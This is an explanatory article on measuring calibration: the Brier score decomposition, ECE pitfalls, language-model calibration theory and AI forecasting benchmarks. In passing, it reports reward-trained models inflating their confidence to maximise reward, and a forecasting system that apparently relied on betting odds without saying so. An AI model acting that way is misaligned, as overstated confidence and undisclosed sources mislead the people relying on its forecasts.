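The Brier score mixes calibration with the ability to tell cases apart. Murphy showed in 1973 how to separate them, and *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives a short derivation. Group the cases by forecast. A share *wₖ* of them gets the forecast *pₖ*, and the event occurs in a fraction *qₖ* of that group. The calculation above applies to each group, with the observed frequency *qₖ* in place of the forecaster's belief, so averaging over the groups gives

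Brier = Σ *wₖ*(*pₖ* − *qₖ*)² + Σ *wₖqₖ*(1 − *qₖ*).

Now let *ȳ* = Σ *wₖqₖ* be the frequency of the event over all cases. The variance of the group frequencies is Σ *wₖ*(*qₖ* − *ȳ*)² = Σ *wₖqₖ*² − *ȳ*². The second sum above equals *ȳ* − Σ *wₖqₖ*², which is therefore *ȳ*(1 − *ȳ*) minus that variance. So

Brier = Σ *wₖ*(*pₖ* − *qₖ*)² − Σ *wₖ*(*qₖ* − *ȳ*)² + *ȳ*(1 − *ȳ*)

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

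Reliability is the squared gap between forecasts and frequencies, so a low value is good, despite the name. Resolution is how far the groups differ from the average rate, and a high value is good. Uncertainty depends only on the cases and equals the score from always forecasting their average rate, so Brier scores from test sets with different average rates are not directly comparable. For example, if an event occurs in 5% of cases, always forecasting 5% scores 0.0475, which looks excellent but requires no knowledge of individual cases.

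The split is exact when all forecasts in a group are identical and approximate when they differ. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) showed that other strictly proper scores, including the log score, split the same way.

For example, suppose that 40 of 100 novel compounds work. Forecaster A says 0.4 every time. Forecaster B says 0.8 for 40 compounds, of which 28 work, and 0.2 for the other 60, of which 12 work. B's three terms are:

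- Reliability: 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.7)² + 0.6 × (0.2 − 0.2)² = 0.004
- Resolution: 0.4 × (0.7 − 0.4)² + 0.6 × (0.2 − 0.4)² = 0.060
- Uncertainty: 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.240

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.04 | lower |
| Brier score | 0.240 | 0.184 | lower |
| Reliability | 0 | 0.004 | lower |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.060 | higher |
| Uncertainty | 0.240 | 0.240 | (same cases) |
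| Log score | 0.673 | 0.556 | lower |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.75 | higher |

A has the better ECE, but B's forecasts are more useful to a chemist who has time to test only 40 of the compounds. She would find 28 that work if she followed B's forecasts. A's forecasts don't help her choose between compounds, so she would have to pick at random and would find about 16.

### Calibration without resolution

Forecaster A is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts do not distinguish between compounds with different outcomes. A network could produce the same forecasts without representing anything about the compounds, so a low ECE on novel cases is no evidence that the network is using a learned concept.

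The problem extends beyond this example. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) proves that for ECE and the other calibration measures then known, replacing all of a forecaster's numbers with their average never increases the measured error, whatever the outcomes. If B had given its average forecast, 0.44, for every compound, the ECE would still be 0.04, but the forecasts would no longer distinguish between compounds.

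Hartline and colleagues propose a new calibration measure under which true probabilities have the lowest expected error. It cannot replace resolution, because as the number of cases grows, any good calibration measure must approach zero for every calibrated forecaster, including one who always gives the correct average rate.

In *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Chidambaram and Ge (2024) show how easily a low ECE can mislead. They took a widely used image classifier that was right about 85% of the time and replaced its confidence in every image with its average accuracy on a separate set of images. Its ECE fell from 0.094 to 0.002, well below the 0.026 from temperature scaling, a standard correction that makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme by a common factor. Its accuracy did not change, but its Brier score rose from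 0.227 to 0.275, while temperature scaling lowered it to 0.220. Part of the rise comes from their choice to give all the other labels equal probabilities. Chidambaram and Ge note that many influential papers report mainly accuracy and ECE, which together would have made the useless correction look like the best one. They recommend always reporting a proper score as well.

Zhu and Ebert point out that statistical correction can always fix reliability but cannot improve resolution. If B learned that its forecasts of 0.8 come true 70% of the time, it could say 0.7 instead, and its Brier score would improve to 0.180. Relabelling cannot improve A's resolution, because A gave every compound the same probability.

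Calibration still matters, because correcting B's forecasts requires outcomes from similar compounds, and a truly novel kind of case has none yet. A's perfect calibration has the same weakness, since it depended on using these compounds' actual success rate of 40%. If A had used a rate of 30% from earlier compounds, its ECE would have been 0.10 and its Brier score 0.250.

### How the choice of bins changes the result

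Researchers use bins because most forecasts are unique. If only one case has a forecast of 0.613, the event's frequency among such cases is either 0 or 1, and even the true probability looks badly wrong. But errors within a bin can cancel out. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.62 to 50 events, of which 25 occur, and 0.68 to 50 others, of which 40 occur. In a bin from 0.6 to 0.7, the average forecast and the frequency are both 0.65, so the measured error is zero. Putting the two groups in separate bins gives an error of 0.12. *Calibrate* (2022) reports that such cancellation is common in practice.

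*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) reports that using more bins generally raises the measured error, partly because fewer errors cancel out and partly because each bin holds fewer cases. Bins can cover equal ranges of probability or hold equal numbers of cases. Equal ranges are a poor choice for a model whose forecasts are nearly always between 80% and 100%, since with ten bins most of the forecasts will fall in just two. Kim and Kang used 10 bins of equal width, and Zollo and colleagues used 12 with equal numbers of cases, so their ECEs are not directly comparable.

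The choice of ECE estimator may matter less than it seems when test sets are large. Chidambaram et al. (2024), in *How Flawed Is ECE?*, compared binned ECE with a smoothed version on image classifiers and found that the two stayed close. Kim and Kang found that changing the ECE estimator changed the gap between stated and token confidence by at most 0.027, while changing the prompt changed it by 0.287. With a few hundred novel cases or fewer, it is safer to fix the bins in advance and report smooth ECE alongside the binned figure.

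### Too few novel cases

B assigned a probability of 0.8 to each of 40 compounds, and 28 of them (70%) worked. A 95% confidence interval for the underlying success rate runs from about 55% to 82%. This includes 80%, so B may not be overconfident. With 280 successes out of 400, the interval would run from 65% to 74%, and B would clearly be overconfident.

Even if B's forecasts were perfectly calibrated, chance alone would produce an ECE of about 0.045 on average. B's 0.04 is therefore no sign of miscalibration, and A's advantage in the table could easily be luck. The problem gets worse with more bins. If 100 forecasts were spread evenly over ten bins, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would typically get an ECE of about 0.10. One check is to simulate outcomes many times, assuming the forecasts are exactly right, and see whether the model's actual ECE is unusually high compared with the simulated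 ones.

The same 100 compounds are enough to show that B has some resolution. The interval for the compounds that B rated at 0.2 runs from about 12% to 32%, far below the interval for those rated at 0.8. Showing that a model separates cases often takes fewer test cases than showing that it is calibrated.

Small samples can also exaggerate resolution. If each bin holds only one compound, every bin has a frequency of 0 or 1, so the formula gives the highest possible resolution even if the forecasts are random. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* makes the related point that the split computed on a sample overstates how good the forecasts would become after recalibration.

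These intervals assume the cases are independent. Forty variants of one molecule may succeed or fail together, in which case they count as far fewer than 40 separate tests. Asking a model the same question 50 times gives a better estimate of its forecast, but the question still counts as one case.

### Good on average, wrong in every group

Suppose a model gives an event a 70% probability in each of 100 familiar cases and 100 novel ones. The event occurs in 90 of the familiar cases and 50 of the novel ones, which is 140 out of 200, or 70%. The pooled ECE is zero, although the model's probability is 20 points too low on the familiar cases and 20 points too high on the novel ones.

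Pooling can also create resolution. If the model had assigned a probability of 0.9 to every familiar case and 0.5 to every novel one, it would be calibrated in both groups, with a pooled resolution of 0.04. But all of this resolution would come from distinguishing familiar cases from novel ones. Among the novel cases, resolution would be zero and the model would predict no better than a coin toss.

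Calibration is always relative to a set of cases. Nakkiran and colleagues define it this way, and note that their explanation of why base models are calibrated has to hold for each test set separately. A test of predictive grip should therefore report every score for the novel cases alone, and for each kind of novelty if there are enough cases. It should also break the results down by any feature that a rival concept might rely on, such as the laboratory that supplied a compound. Researchers have to choose these groups before they see the outcomes, because someone who checks 20 well-calibrated groups at the 95% level should expect one to look miscalibrated by chance.

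### Recalibrating on the test set

Recalibration is a legitimate way to improve forecasts, as long as the correction is fitted and tested on separate data. Chidambaram and Ge fitted their corrections on 10,000 images and tested them on 40,000 others. Zollo and colleagues randomly split each dataset, using 40% for fitting and 60% for testing, and averaged the results over ten splits.

A researcher who instead fits the correction on the test cases can make any forecaster look calibrated, even one who guesses at random. For example, replacing each of B's forecasts with the observed frequency in its group gives forecasts of 0.7 and 0.2 and an ECE of zero. Trying several temperatures or ways of eliciting a probability and keeping whichever scores best on the test set is a milder version of the same mistake.

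Fitting the correction on separate but familiar cases is valid, but the correction may not help with novel ones. Kim and Kang found that a correction fitted to token scores under one prompt did not carry over to another, even though the questions and answers were the same. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* tested a method that retrains the model to give better-calibrated confidence. In one comparison, the model answered each question several times, and its confidence was the average of the numbers it stated when it gave its most common answer. The ECE fell from 0.176 to 0.097 on questions like those used in training, and from 0.305 to 0.182 on unfamiliar ones. The retrained model was still slightly worse calibrated on unfamiliar questions than the original had been on familiar ones.

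With enough novel cases, a researcher can fit the correction on some and test it on the rest. The resulting scores then measure the model combined with a correction fitted to novel outcomes. No such correction is available for the first case of a new kind, so the results should also include the uncorrected scores on the same test cases.

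## Why language models are calibrated on familiar questions and lose it on unfamiliar ones

Base models learn only to predict the next token of existing text, but their semantic confidence (how often a model's sampled answers agree) often matches their accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues propose an explanation that applies only to questions resembling the training data.

### How next-token training can produce calibration

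A language model's training loss on a text is the sum of −ln *p* over the tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. This sum equals −ln of the probability the model gave to the whole text. Pretraining therefore uses the log score, and the expected loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true ones.

Suppose a model is overconfident on some questions. It gives its most common answer 70% of the time, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Now multiply the probability of every wording of that answer by 0.643 and rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to one. The most common answer drops to 60% and the other answers rise from 30% to 40% in total. The average loss per question falls by

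0.4 ln(0.4/0.3) − 0.6 ln(0.7/0.6) ≈ 0.115 − 0.092 = 0.023.

Training changes the weights to reduce the loss, so it should make this change if the network can learn it easily. Nakkiran and colleagues fully prove only one of the three steps in this argument.

They prove that a model's semantic confidence is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss on those questions. The adjustment may treat each level of confidence differently, for example by lowering confidence wherever it is 70% and raising it wherever it is 40%. They also prove a version of this result for models that are only nearly calibrated.

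They assume that pretraining leaves no easily learned improvement unused. An earlier theorem by Błasiok and colleagues partly supports this. If a small network can compute the adjustments, they cannot improve the best network of a slightly larger size, though training may not find that network.

Finally, they need to know when an adjustment is easy to learn. A model writes one token at a time, so it can't lower the probability of the answer "Paris" in one step. It has to lower each token's probability according to how likely that token is to lead to "Paris". If a token leads there with probability *g*, the model has to multiply that token's probability by 0.643*g* + (1 − *g*) before rescaling. For the opening token "Paris", *g* is about 1 and the factor is 0.643. For "It's", which could continue with "Paris" or "Lyon", *g* might be 0.5 and the factor 0.82. The model therefore has to be able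 to estimate which answer each token is likely to lead to, even before it writes the first one. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit can compute the adjusted probabilities from these estimates, so a network could easily represent the adjustment. They conjecture that a network could also learn it easily.

Together, the three steps predict that a base model will be calibrated on questions where it can estimate the distribution of its own answers in advance. Researchers can check this condition without an answer key because it doesn't require the model to identify the correct answer.

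### Tests across model families

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, with half a billion to about 70 billion weights. The questions came from GSM8K (school maths problems), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition maths), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (facts that earlier GPT models often got wrong). Each prompt included five examples that showed the model whether to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for maths questions only, with a chain of thought (written reasoning before the answer).

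Nearly all the base models, including models with fewer than a billion weights, were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. More accurate models were not better calibrated. This fits the theory, since a weak model that is right 20% of the time can be calibrated if it gives its most common answer only 20% of the time.

Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, and most of these were overconfident. Training on rewards does not encourage a model to keep its probabilities calibrated. If its most common answer is right 60% of the time and every other answer is right less often, it earns the most reward by giving that answer every time. Its semantic confidence then rises to 100% while its accuracy stays at 60%.

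A comparison of three versions of Mistral 7B suggests that the type of loss affects calibration more than instruction training itself does. The base model and a version trained to imitate example answers, using the same loss as in pretraining, were both better calibrated than a third version, which was further trained with direct preference optimisation. That method raises the probability of answers people preferred relative to answers they rejected, and it does not use a proper score. But the comparison covers only one family of models, and the third version also had more training than the others.

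Chain-of-thought reasoning disrupted calibration even in base models. On a hard maths problem, a model usually can't predict its answer until it has worked through the steps, so the theory no longer predicts that it will be calibrated. The base models were underconfident. For example, if 30 of 50 chains of thought end in the same answer and the other 20 contain various mistakes, the semantic confidence is 60%, although the most common answer is almost always right. Post-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on the school problems and overconfident on the competition problems.

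Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the condition directly. They added a small set of trainable weights to five Qwen2.5 base models and trained these weights to immediately state the answer the original model would eventually give. The original model was well calibrated where this training worked well and poorly calibrated where it worked badly. It worked badly for models using chains of thought and for the smallest model when it answered in sentences. The evidence is a correlation across 15 combinations of model and answer style on one dataset, but it explains an exception that model type and answer style alone would not have predicted.

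### Where the argument stops

To explain calibration on TriviaQA, Nakkiran and colleagues have to assume that similar questions make up a reasonably large part of the pretraining data. Otherwise, correcting the model's confidence on them would barely affect the training loss. If a type of question makes up one in a million training texts, correcting the model's confidence on it contributes only a millionth of the 0.023 reduction in the example above, and correcting it on a type of question that nobody has asked yet doesn't reduce the training loss at all.

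Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect calibration on TruthfulQA, a collection of questions about common misconceptions. Many people write that we use only 10% of our brains, so a model that accurately predicts text could give that answer with high confidence and be wrong. The same could happen with questions about an untested drug if past articles about similar drugs were too optimistic.

Calibration could still carry over to novel cases if the model's confidence depends on the strength of the evidence for an answer. If its confidence depends on familiar phrasing instead, the model could be just as well calibrated on its training data but overconfident about a new drug described in familiar medical language.

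### What networks do far from their data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that a common type of classifier assigns almost full confidence to one answer when inputs are extreme enough. These classifiers are networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions and applies one linear formula in each. An input multiplied by larger and larger numbers eventually enters a region that extends to infinity and stays there. From then on, the score of each class changes at a constant rate.

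A function called softmax converts these scores into probabilities. With two classes, the probability of the leading class is 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)), where *d* is its lead in score over the other. Suppose this lead is half the input's distance from the origin. The network's confidence is then 73% at a distance of 2, 99.3% at 10 and 99.995% at 20, even if no training example was farther out than 3. Temperature scaling doesn't solve the problem, because dividing the scores by 2 means the network reaches the same confidence at twice the distance.

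The theorem applies only when inputs can grow without limit, so it does not directly cover images, whose pixel values have a maximum. It also depends on the type of network. Hein and colleagues proved that networks whose units respond only near training points give almost equal probabilities to all classes far from those points. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) shows that averaging a ReLU network's predictions over a bell-shaped distribution of weights keeps its confidence below a fixed limit under 100%. This limit does not make the network's probabilities match how often each class occurs.

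Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), a different group from the one that studied video models, found nearly the opposite in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. They tested image and text networks on eight datasets with shifts such as added noise, or sketches in place of photographs. To measure each shift, they trained a small classifier to tell the new inputs from the training inputs. The easier this was, the closer the network's predictions tended to come to a single constant, which was roughly the best prediction possible without seeing the input. For classification, that constant is the frequency of each class in the training data. Networks that predicted both a value and its uncertainty predicted more uncertainty as the inputs became less like the training data.

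Kang and colleagues traced this to the size of the activations. After training, a layer's weights respond strongly to only a few directions in its input. Unfamiliar inputs have less of their activation along those directions, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer. What remains comes mostly from the biases, constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. When the researchers set the signal in a late layer to zero, the output was close to the best constant prediction. They proved parts of this account, but only for simplified ReLU networks. They also found exceptions, including adversarial images, and say they do not know exactly when the pattern holds.

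*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra et al., 2026) describes when to expect each behaviour. Errors grow without limit in networks that predict an unrestricted number from a few inputs and do not normalise their activations (rescale them to a standard size). For example, a ReLU network trained on *y* = *x*² for *x* between −3 and 3 follows a straight line beyond 3, roughly 6*x* − 9. It predicts about 27 at *x* = 6 (the right answer is 36) and about 171 at *x* = 30 (the right answer is 900). According to the paper, softmax outputs, normalisation and inputs with many dimensions make predictions more likely to drift towards a constant.

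Softmax alone can't be enough, because Hein's overconfident classifiers use it too. The important difference seems to be whether the activations grow or shrink. Hein and colleagues multiply the input by ever larger numbers, so the activations grow with it. A noisy photograph has no larger pixel values than a clear one and contains fewer of the patterns that the layers respond to, so the activations shrink. Large language models normalise their activations and read tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so nobody can scale up their input in this way, and Hein's theorem does not apply to them directly. Kang and colleagues tested only one text dataset, with a small network that classified product reviews. Neither result settles what a large language model does with an unfamiliar question.

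Drifting towards a constant prediction is safer than growing more certain, but it doesn't show that a model can predict outcomes, because a constant forecast doesn't distinguish one case from another. Developers can still make some use of the drift. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict the reward for each possible action: +1 for labelling an image correctly, −4 for labelling it wrongly and 0 for declining to answer. With ten classes, a random label earns −3.5 on average, so a network that falls back on the best constant prediction will decline. These networks declined more often as the images became stranger. Ordinary classifiers, whose training labels always named a class, almost never declined and earned much less on the strangest images.

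### Calibration and caution can conflict

*Calibrated and uncertain?* (Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser, 2025) compared six methods of estimating probabilities, four of which used neural networks, on artificial data with known probabilities. All six were reasonably well calibrated on the test sets, but none of the four network methods consistently became less certain away from the training data. The study used only three datasets, and Grefsrud and colleagues warn against generalising from it.

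They also explain why calibration and caution can pull in different directions. Suppose *s* of *N* similar compounds have worked. A simple family of estimates for the next one is

(*s* + α)/(*N* + 2α),

where a larger α pulls the estimate more strongly towards 50%. Only α = 0 gives an estimate that is right on average whatever the true success rate. But after a single success, that estimate is 100%. With α = 1 it is 67%, which is far more sensible for one observation, though it is biased towards 50%. After 700 successes in 1,000 trials, the two estimates are 70.0% and 69.96%, so the choice no longer matters. A test set full of familiar cases therefore can't distinguish a cautious method from a reckless one.

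### Attempts at repair

The usual remedy is to correct a model's probabilities after training. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 finding by Ovadia and colleagues that such corrections work poorly under distribution shift. Two methods from 2026 change the training instead.

In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained language models to state their confidence before reasoning and again after answering. Before reasoning, the model can only estimate how often it solves problems like this one, so the training target is the share of its attempts at the problem that succeed. After answering, the target is whether that answer is correct. The model gains reward for correct answers and loses reward in proportion to the squared gap between its stated confidence and the target, as in the Brier score.

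Finlay and colleagues trained models with 7 billion and 30 billion weights on 30,000 maths problems with numerical answers. They then tested the confidence the models stated after answering similar problems (BigMathDigits), difficult multiple-choice science questions (GPQA), and questions from two other sets, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The last column below shows the Brier score from giving every answer a confidence equal to the model's accuracy on that test, calculated from the accuracies they report.

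| Model and test | ECE before training | ECE, rewarded for correctness only | ECE, CALIBER | Brier score, CALIBER | Brier score, constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, BigMathDigits | 0.208 | 0.211 | 0.028 | 0.130 | 0.172 |
| 7B, GPQA | 0.419 | 0.609 | 0.093 | 0.246 | 0.236 |
| 7B, TriviaQA | 0.276 | 0.317 | 0.082 | 0.173 | 0.233 |
| 7B, SimpleQA | 0.720 | 0.789 | 0.296 | 0.163 | 0.048 |
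| 30B, BigMathDigits | 0.137 | 0.162 | 0.022 | 0.115 | 0.150 |
| 30B, GPQA | 0.248 | 0.400 | 0.025 | 0.205 | 0.244 |
| 30B, TriviaQA | 0.298 | 0.418 | 0.111 | 0.170 | 0.245 |
| 30B, SimpleQA | 0.887 | 0.942 | 0.399 | 0.214 | 0.047 |

Rewarding only correct answers raised the expected calibration error (ECE) on every test. This agrees with what Nakkiran and colleagues predicted, though they measured semantic confidence and these tests used the models' stated numerical confidence. On SimpleQA, the larger model got 5% of its answers right with a stated confidence close to 100%.

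CALIBER lowered the ECE everywhere, notably even on trivia, although the training used only maths. But on SimpleQA, its Brier scores are more than three times those of constant confidence, and the smaller model also does slightly worse than constant confidence on GPQA. The comparison slightly favours constant confidence, which relies on knowing the accuracy on a new test in advance. Still, a model that is right 5% of the time needs to express much more doubt than these models do.

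In one experiment, Finlay and colleagues swapped the two training targets. On familiar maths problems, the smaller model's ECE was slightly better with the targets swapped (0.024 instead of 0.028), so a developer who tested only on those problems would have chosen the swapped version. But on SimpleQA, that version's ECE was far worse, at 0.529 instead of 0.296.

Xie and colleagues note that networks are often best calibrated early in training. Later training adds a little accuracy but makes them overconfident. This is consistent with the theory of Nakkiran and colleagues, which concerns loss on test questions. A network that sees a small dataset many times can keep reducing its training loss by becoming more certain of answers it has memorised, while its test loss rises.

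Their method saves a copy of the network when its calibration is best. Training then continues with two penalties, one for moving away from the copy's predictions and one based on how close each example lies to the centre of each class in the copy's activations. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles, and tested it on three other multiple-choice sets, ARC-Challenge (harder science questions), SciQ (also science) and CommonsenseQA. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, expected calibration error fell from 18.3% to 9.3% on ARC-Challenge, from 6.7% to 2.5% on SciQ, and from 25.4% to 12.5% on CommonsenseQA. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell by about two percentage points.

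### Are these test sets novel?

The questions in these tests differ from the ones used for fine-tuning, but most are not novel in the sense used here. TriviaQA dates from 2017, and its answers are established facts that the pretraining data may well contain. Because a model can rarely answer a trivia question without recalling the fact, testing its confidence on trivia shows whether it can tell what it remembers from what it doesn't. That is useful, but it shows little about whether the model can predict something nobody knows yet. GPQA comes closer because many of its questions require several steps of reasoning, but experts already knew the answers when they wrote the questions.

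The results of Xie and colleagues also suggest that some of the apparent effect of unfamiliarity is really an effect of difficulty. They tested Llama 3 on ARC-Challenge both after fine-tuning it on that set and after fine-tuning it on ARC-Easy:

| Test | Fine-tuned on | ECE, ordinary fine-tuning | ECE, with the saved copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | ARC-Easy | 6.5% | 1.7% |
| ARC-Challenge | ARC-Challenge | 17.2% | 3.6% |
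| ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | 18.3% | 9.3% |

With ordinary fine-tuning, moving from ARC-Easy to ARC-Challenge nearly triples the error. But the error is almost as large when the model has been fine-tuned on ARC-Challenge itself (the middle row), so the questions' difficulty, rather than distribution shift, accounts for nearly all of the increase. Familiarity matters more for the repair, which removes 13.6 points of error when the fine-tuning questions match the test and 9.0 when they don't.

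### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that produces a set or range of outcomes instead of a probability. The set or range is guaranteed to contain the right outcome at least, say, 90% of the time, even if the model's own probabilities are poor.

Suppose a network predicts the potency of compounds. A chemist measures 99 compounds that the network did not train on and sorts the network's errors from smallest to largest. If the 90th error is 5 units, she gives every new prediction a range of 5 units either way. The next compound's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the other 99, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This holds however the network works. A worse network produces larger errors on the 99 compounds, so its ranges are wider.

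The argument assumes that the cases are exchangeable. Grefsrud and colleagues call a sequence exchangeable if we would give it the same probability with its cases in any order. The assumption is reasonable if the chemist draws all 100 compounds at random from the same collection. It fails if the 100th belongs to a new chemical family, because she then has reason to expect its error to be among the largest. If half of the network's errors in the new family exceed 5 units, her 90% ranges will contain the true potency only 50% of the time, and she couldn't learn this from the first 99 errors.

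Statisticians can sometimes restore the guarantee by giving more weight to the old cases that most resemble the new ones. They need to know how much more common each type of compound is among the new cases, and the old data must contain some compounds of every type, because a missing type can't be reweighted.

The chemist can also set a new range using compounds from the new family. If she measures nine of them, chosen at random, and uses the largest prediction error as her range, a tenth random compound from the family has a 90% chance of falling within it. With so few measurements, the range may be too wide to be useful.

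## Forecasting events that have not yet happened

Questions about future events are the best way to guard against recall, because no model can have trained on the answers, as the research organisation Epoch AI points out. A model can still find other people's forecasts, such as the price on a betting market. The best AI systems now score about as well as expert human forecasters on future events. It is much harder to tell how much of that success comes from concepts the underlying models learned.

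### How ForecastBench works

In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) call ForecastBench the most widely used academic benchmark for forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, releases 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Software generates half of them from databases of share prices, economic statistics, temperatures, armed conflicts and Wikipedia pages. These dataset questions typically ask for the probability that a value will be higher on a later date than it is now.

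The other half are market questions, which come from platforms where people bet on public events or forecast them, such as Polymarket and Metaculus. On a betting market, a contract that costs 36 cents and pays $1 if an event occurs implies a probability of about 36%. The prompt for each market question shows the contract's price, or the crowd's forecast on platforms without betting, from ten days before the forecast is due.

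Forecasters who join at different times answer different questions, so the institute adjusts scores for difficulty. Kevin Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, sets out the method. (He is not the Murphy who split the Brier score.) The difficulty of a market question is the squared error of the market's own price on the day the forecast is due. For a dataset question, a statistical model estimates the difficulty from how well all the forecasters did. The score is then

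adjusted score = average of [(*p* − *y*)² − difficulty] + *C*

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √adjusted score),

where *p* is the forecast, *y* is the outcome and *C* is the average difficulty of all the questions. A perfect forecaster gets 100, and one who always says 50% gets 50.

The human comparison comes from 39 superforecasters, people whom researchers selected for their forecasting record, who answered one round of questions in July 2024. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a forum post that recomputes the scores from the institute's published data, gives their Brier score on market questions as 0.0830 and the market's as 0.1003, a difference of −0.0173. Adding this difference to *C*, which was 0.0769 in August 2026, gives them an adjusted score of 0.0596 and an index of 75.6.

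### From the first leaderboards to parity

On the questions from July 2024, the superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.111, according to Alur and colleagues. The best language model on the original leaderboard scored 0.133, and the median forecast in a survey of the public scored 0.145.

By January 2026, superforecasters led the best AI systems by 0.017 after adjusting for difficulty. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, equated this lead to about a year of progress and projected that AI would catch up in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported that superforecasters still led on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8 on the Brier Index. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has a stake in the comparison.

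The Forecasting Research Institute's July 2026 announcement, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, lists systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. AI systems had already matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May. By July, Cassi's system had become the first AI to rank above them on market questions. The institute considers this significant because market questions often require judgement about one-off events.

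"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equally good". The institute's test gave Cassi's system a p-value of 0.41, meaning chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 41% of the time if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. The p-values for the xAI and Google DeepMind systems were between 0.14 and 0.16. A test with few questions can miss a real difference, and by August only 57 of the 90 market questions the superforecasters answered had a known outcome.

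The biggest problem is that the institute last polled superforecasters in 2024. Today's systems answered different questions, so the comparison depends on the difficulty adjustment, and the institute warns that this extrapolation becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment adds that the superforecasters had to answer many questions quickly and without the teamwork that usually improves their forecasts. AI developers have also had two years to study the format of the dataset questions. The institute has announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, which should allow a comparison on the same questions.

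The index also changes when the question pool changes, even if nobody's forecasts do. The superforecasters' score on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August because *C* rose as harder questions entered the pool. The best AI score rose only from 75.8 to 76.6, but this understates the improvement. Dominus calculates that the market's own price on the due date would have scored 76.3 in April and 72.3 in August. The best AI system was therefore slightly behind the market in April and ahead of it in August.

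Tournament results support the same conclusion. When the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) launched its FutureEval benchmark in February, its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI, and the platform projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on September 5 an AI system won the platform's seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth. These results don't settle the question either. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches.

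### How far the market price explains the scores

A program that repeats the displayed market price needs no concept of elections or wars. Dominus estimates that it would have scored a Brier Index of 70.9 on market questions in August 2026, and 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard did no better. The superforecasters, who also saw the price, beat it by 4.7 points and Cassi's system by 5.7.

Dominus also tested whether 527 entries differed significantly from the market. 442 were significantly worse and none was significantly better after a correction for multiple tests. The test uses the market price on the due date, which is ten days newer than the displayed price and more accurate (a Brier score of 0.077 instead of 0.084). Matching it is therefore harder than copying the displayed price, although the post describes the two as the same.

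Without the correction, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) both beat the market. Dominus argues that these two don't need the correction because other people had already singled them out. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human standard from the start, but less convincing for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out because it had scored well on largely the same questions.

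The institute also ran its own baseline models on the same questions with and without the price. Their median index was 51.5 without the price, barely better than always forecasting 50%, and 68.1 with it. Even with the price, the models scored lower than the price alone, so their adjustments to it made the forecasts worse on average.

A forecast may be close to the market price without being copied from it, since two good forecasters will often agree. Copying is fairly clear for GPT-4.5, which submitted the exact market value on 26 of 122 questions. It is harder to judge in other cases. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) had four AI systems with web search forecast all 104 matches about a day in advance. All four systems' probabilities correlated with those from the betting odds at 0.97 to 0.99, but Gemini rarely mentioned the odds. It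 may have used them without saying so, or it may have drawn similar conclusions from the same team news.

None of the four systems forecast better than the betting odds. The best had a Brier score of 0.471, compared with 0.469 for the odds. On this version of the score, where lower is better, giving all three results equal probability scores 0.667. All four also lost money on the bets they placed against the market's favourite result.

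Dataset questions have no market price, but a forecaster can use past frequencies instead. Murphy built a baseline that uses no language model. It repeats the market price on market questions and gives the historical rate on dataset questions, such as 99% for questions about swimming world records and 0% for questions about whether a new vaccine will exist. On 400 past ForecastBench questions, this baseline had an index of 69.9. Of the four AI systems Murphy compared with it, only his own was significantly better overall, at 73.3. An earlier Cassi system scored 70.8. On questions about share prices, every method whose results Murphy broke down by source did about as well as a coin toss.

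### What the surrounding system adds

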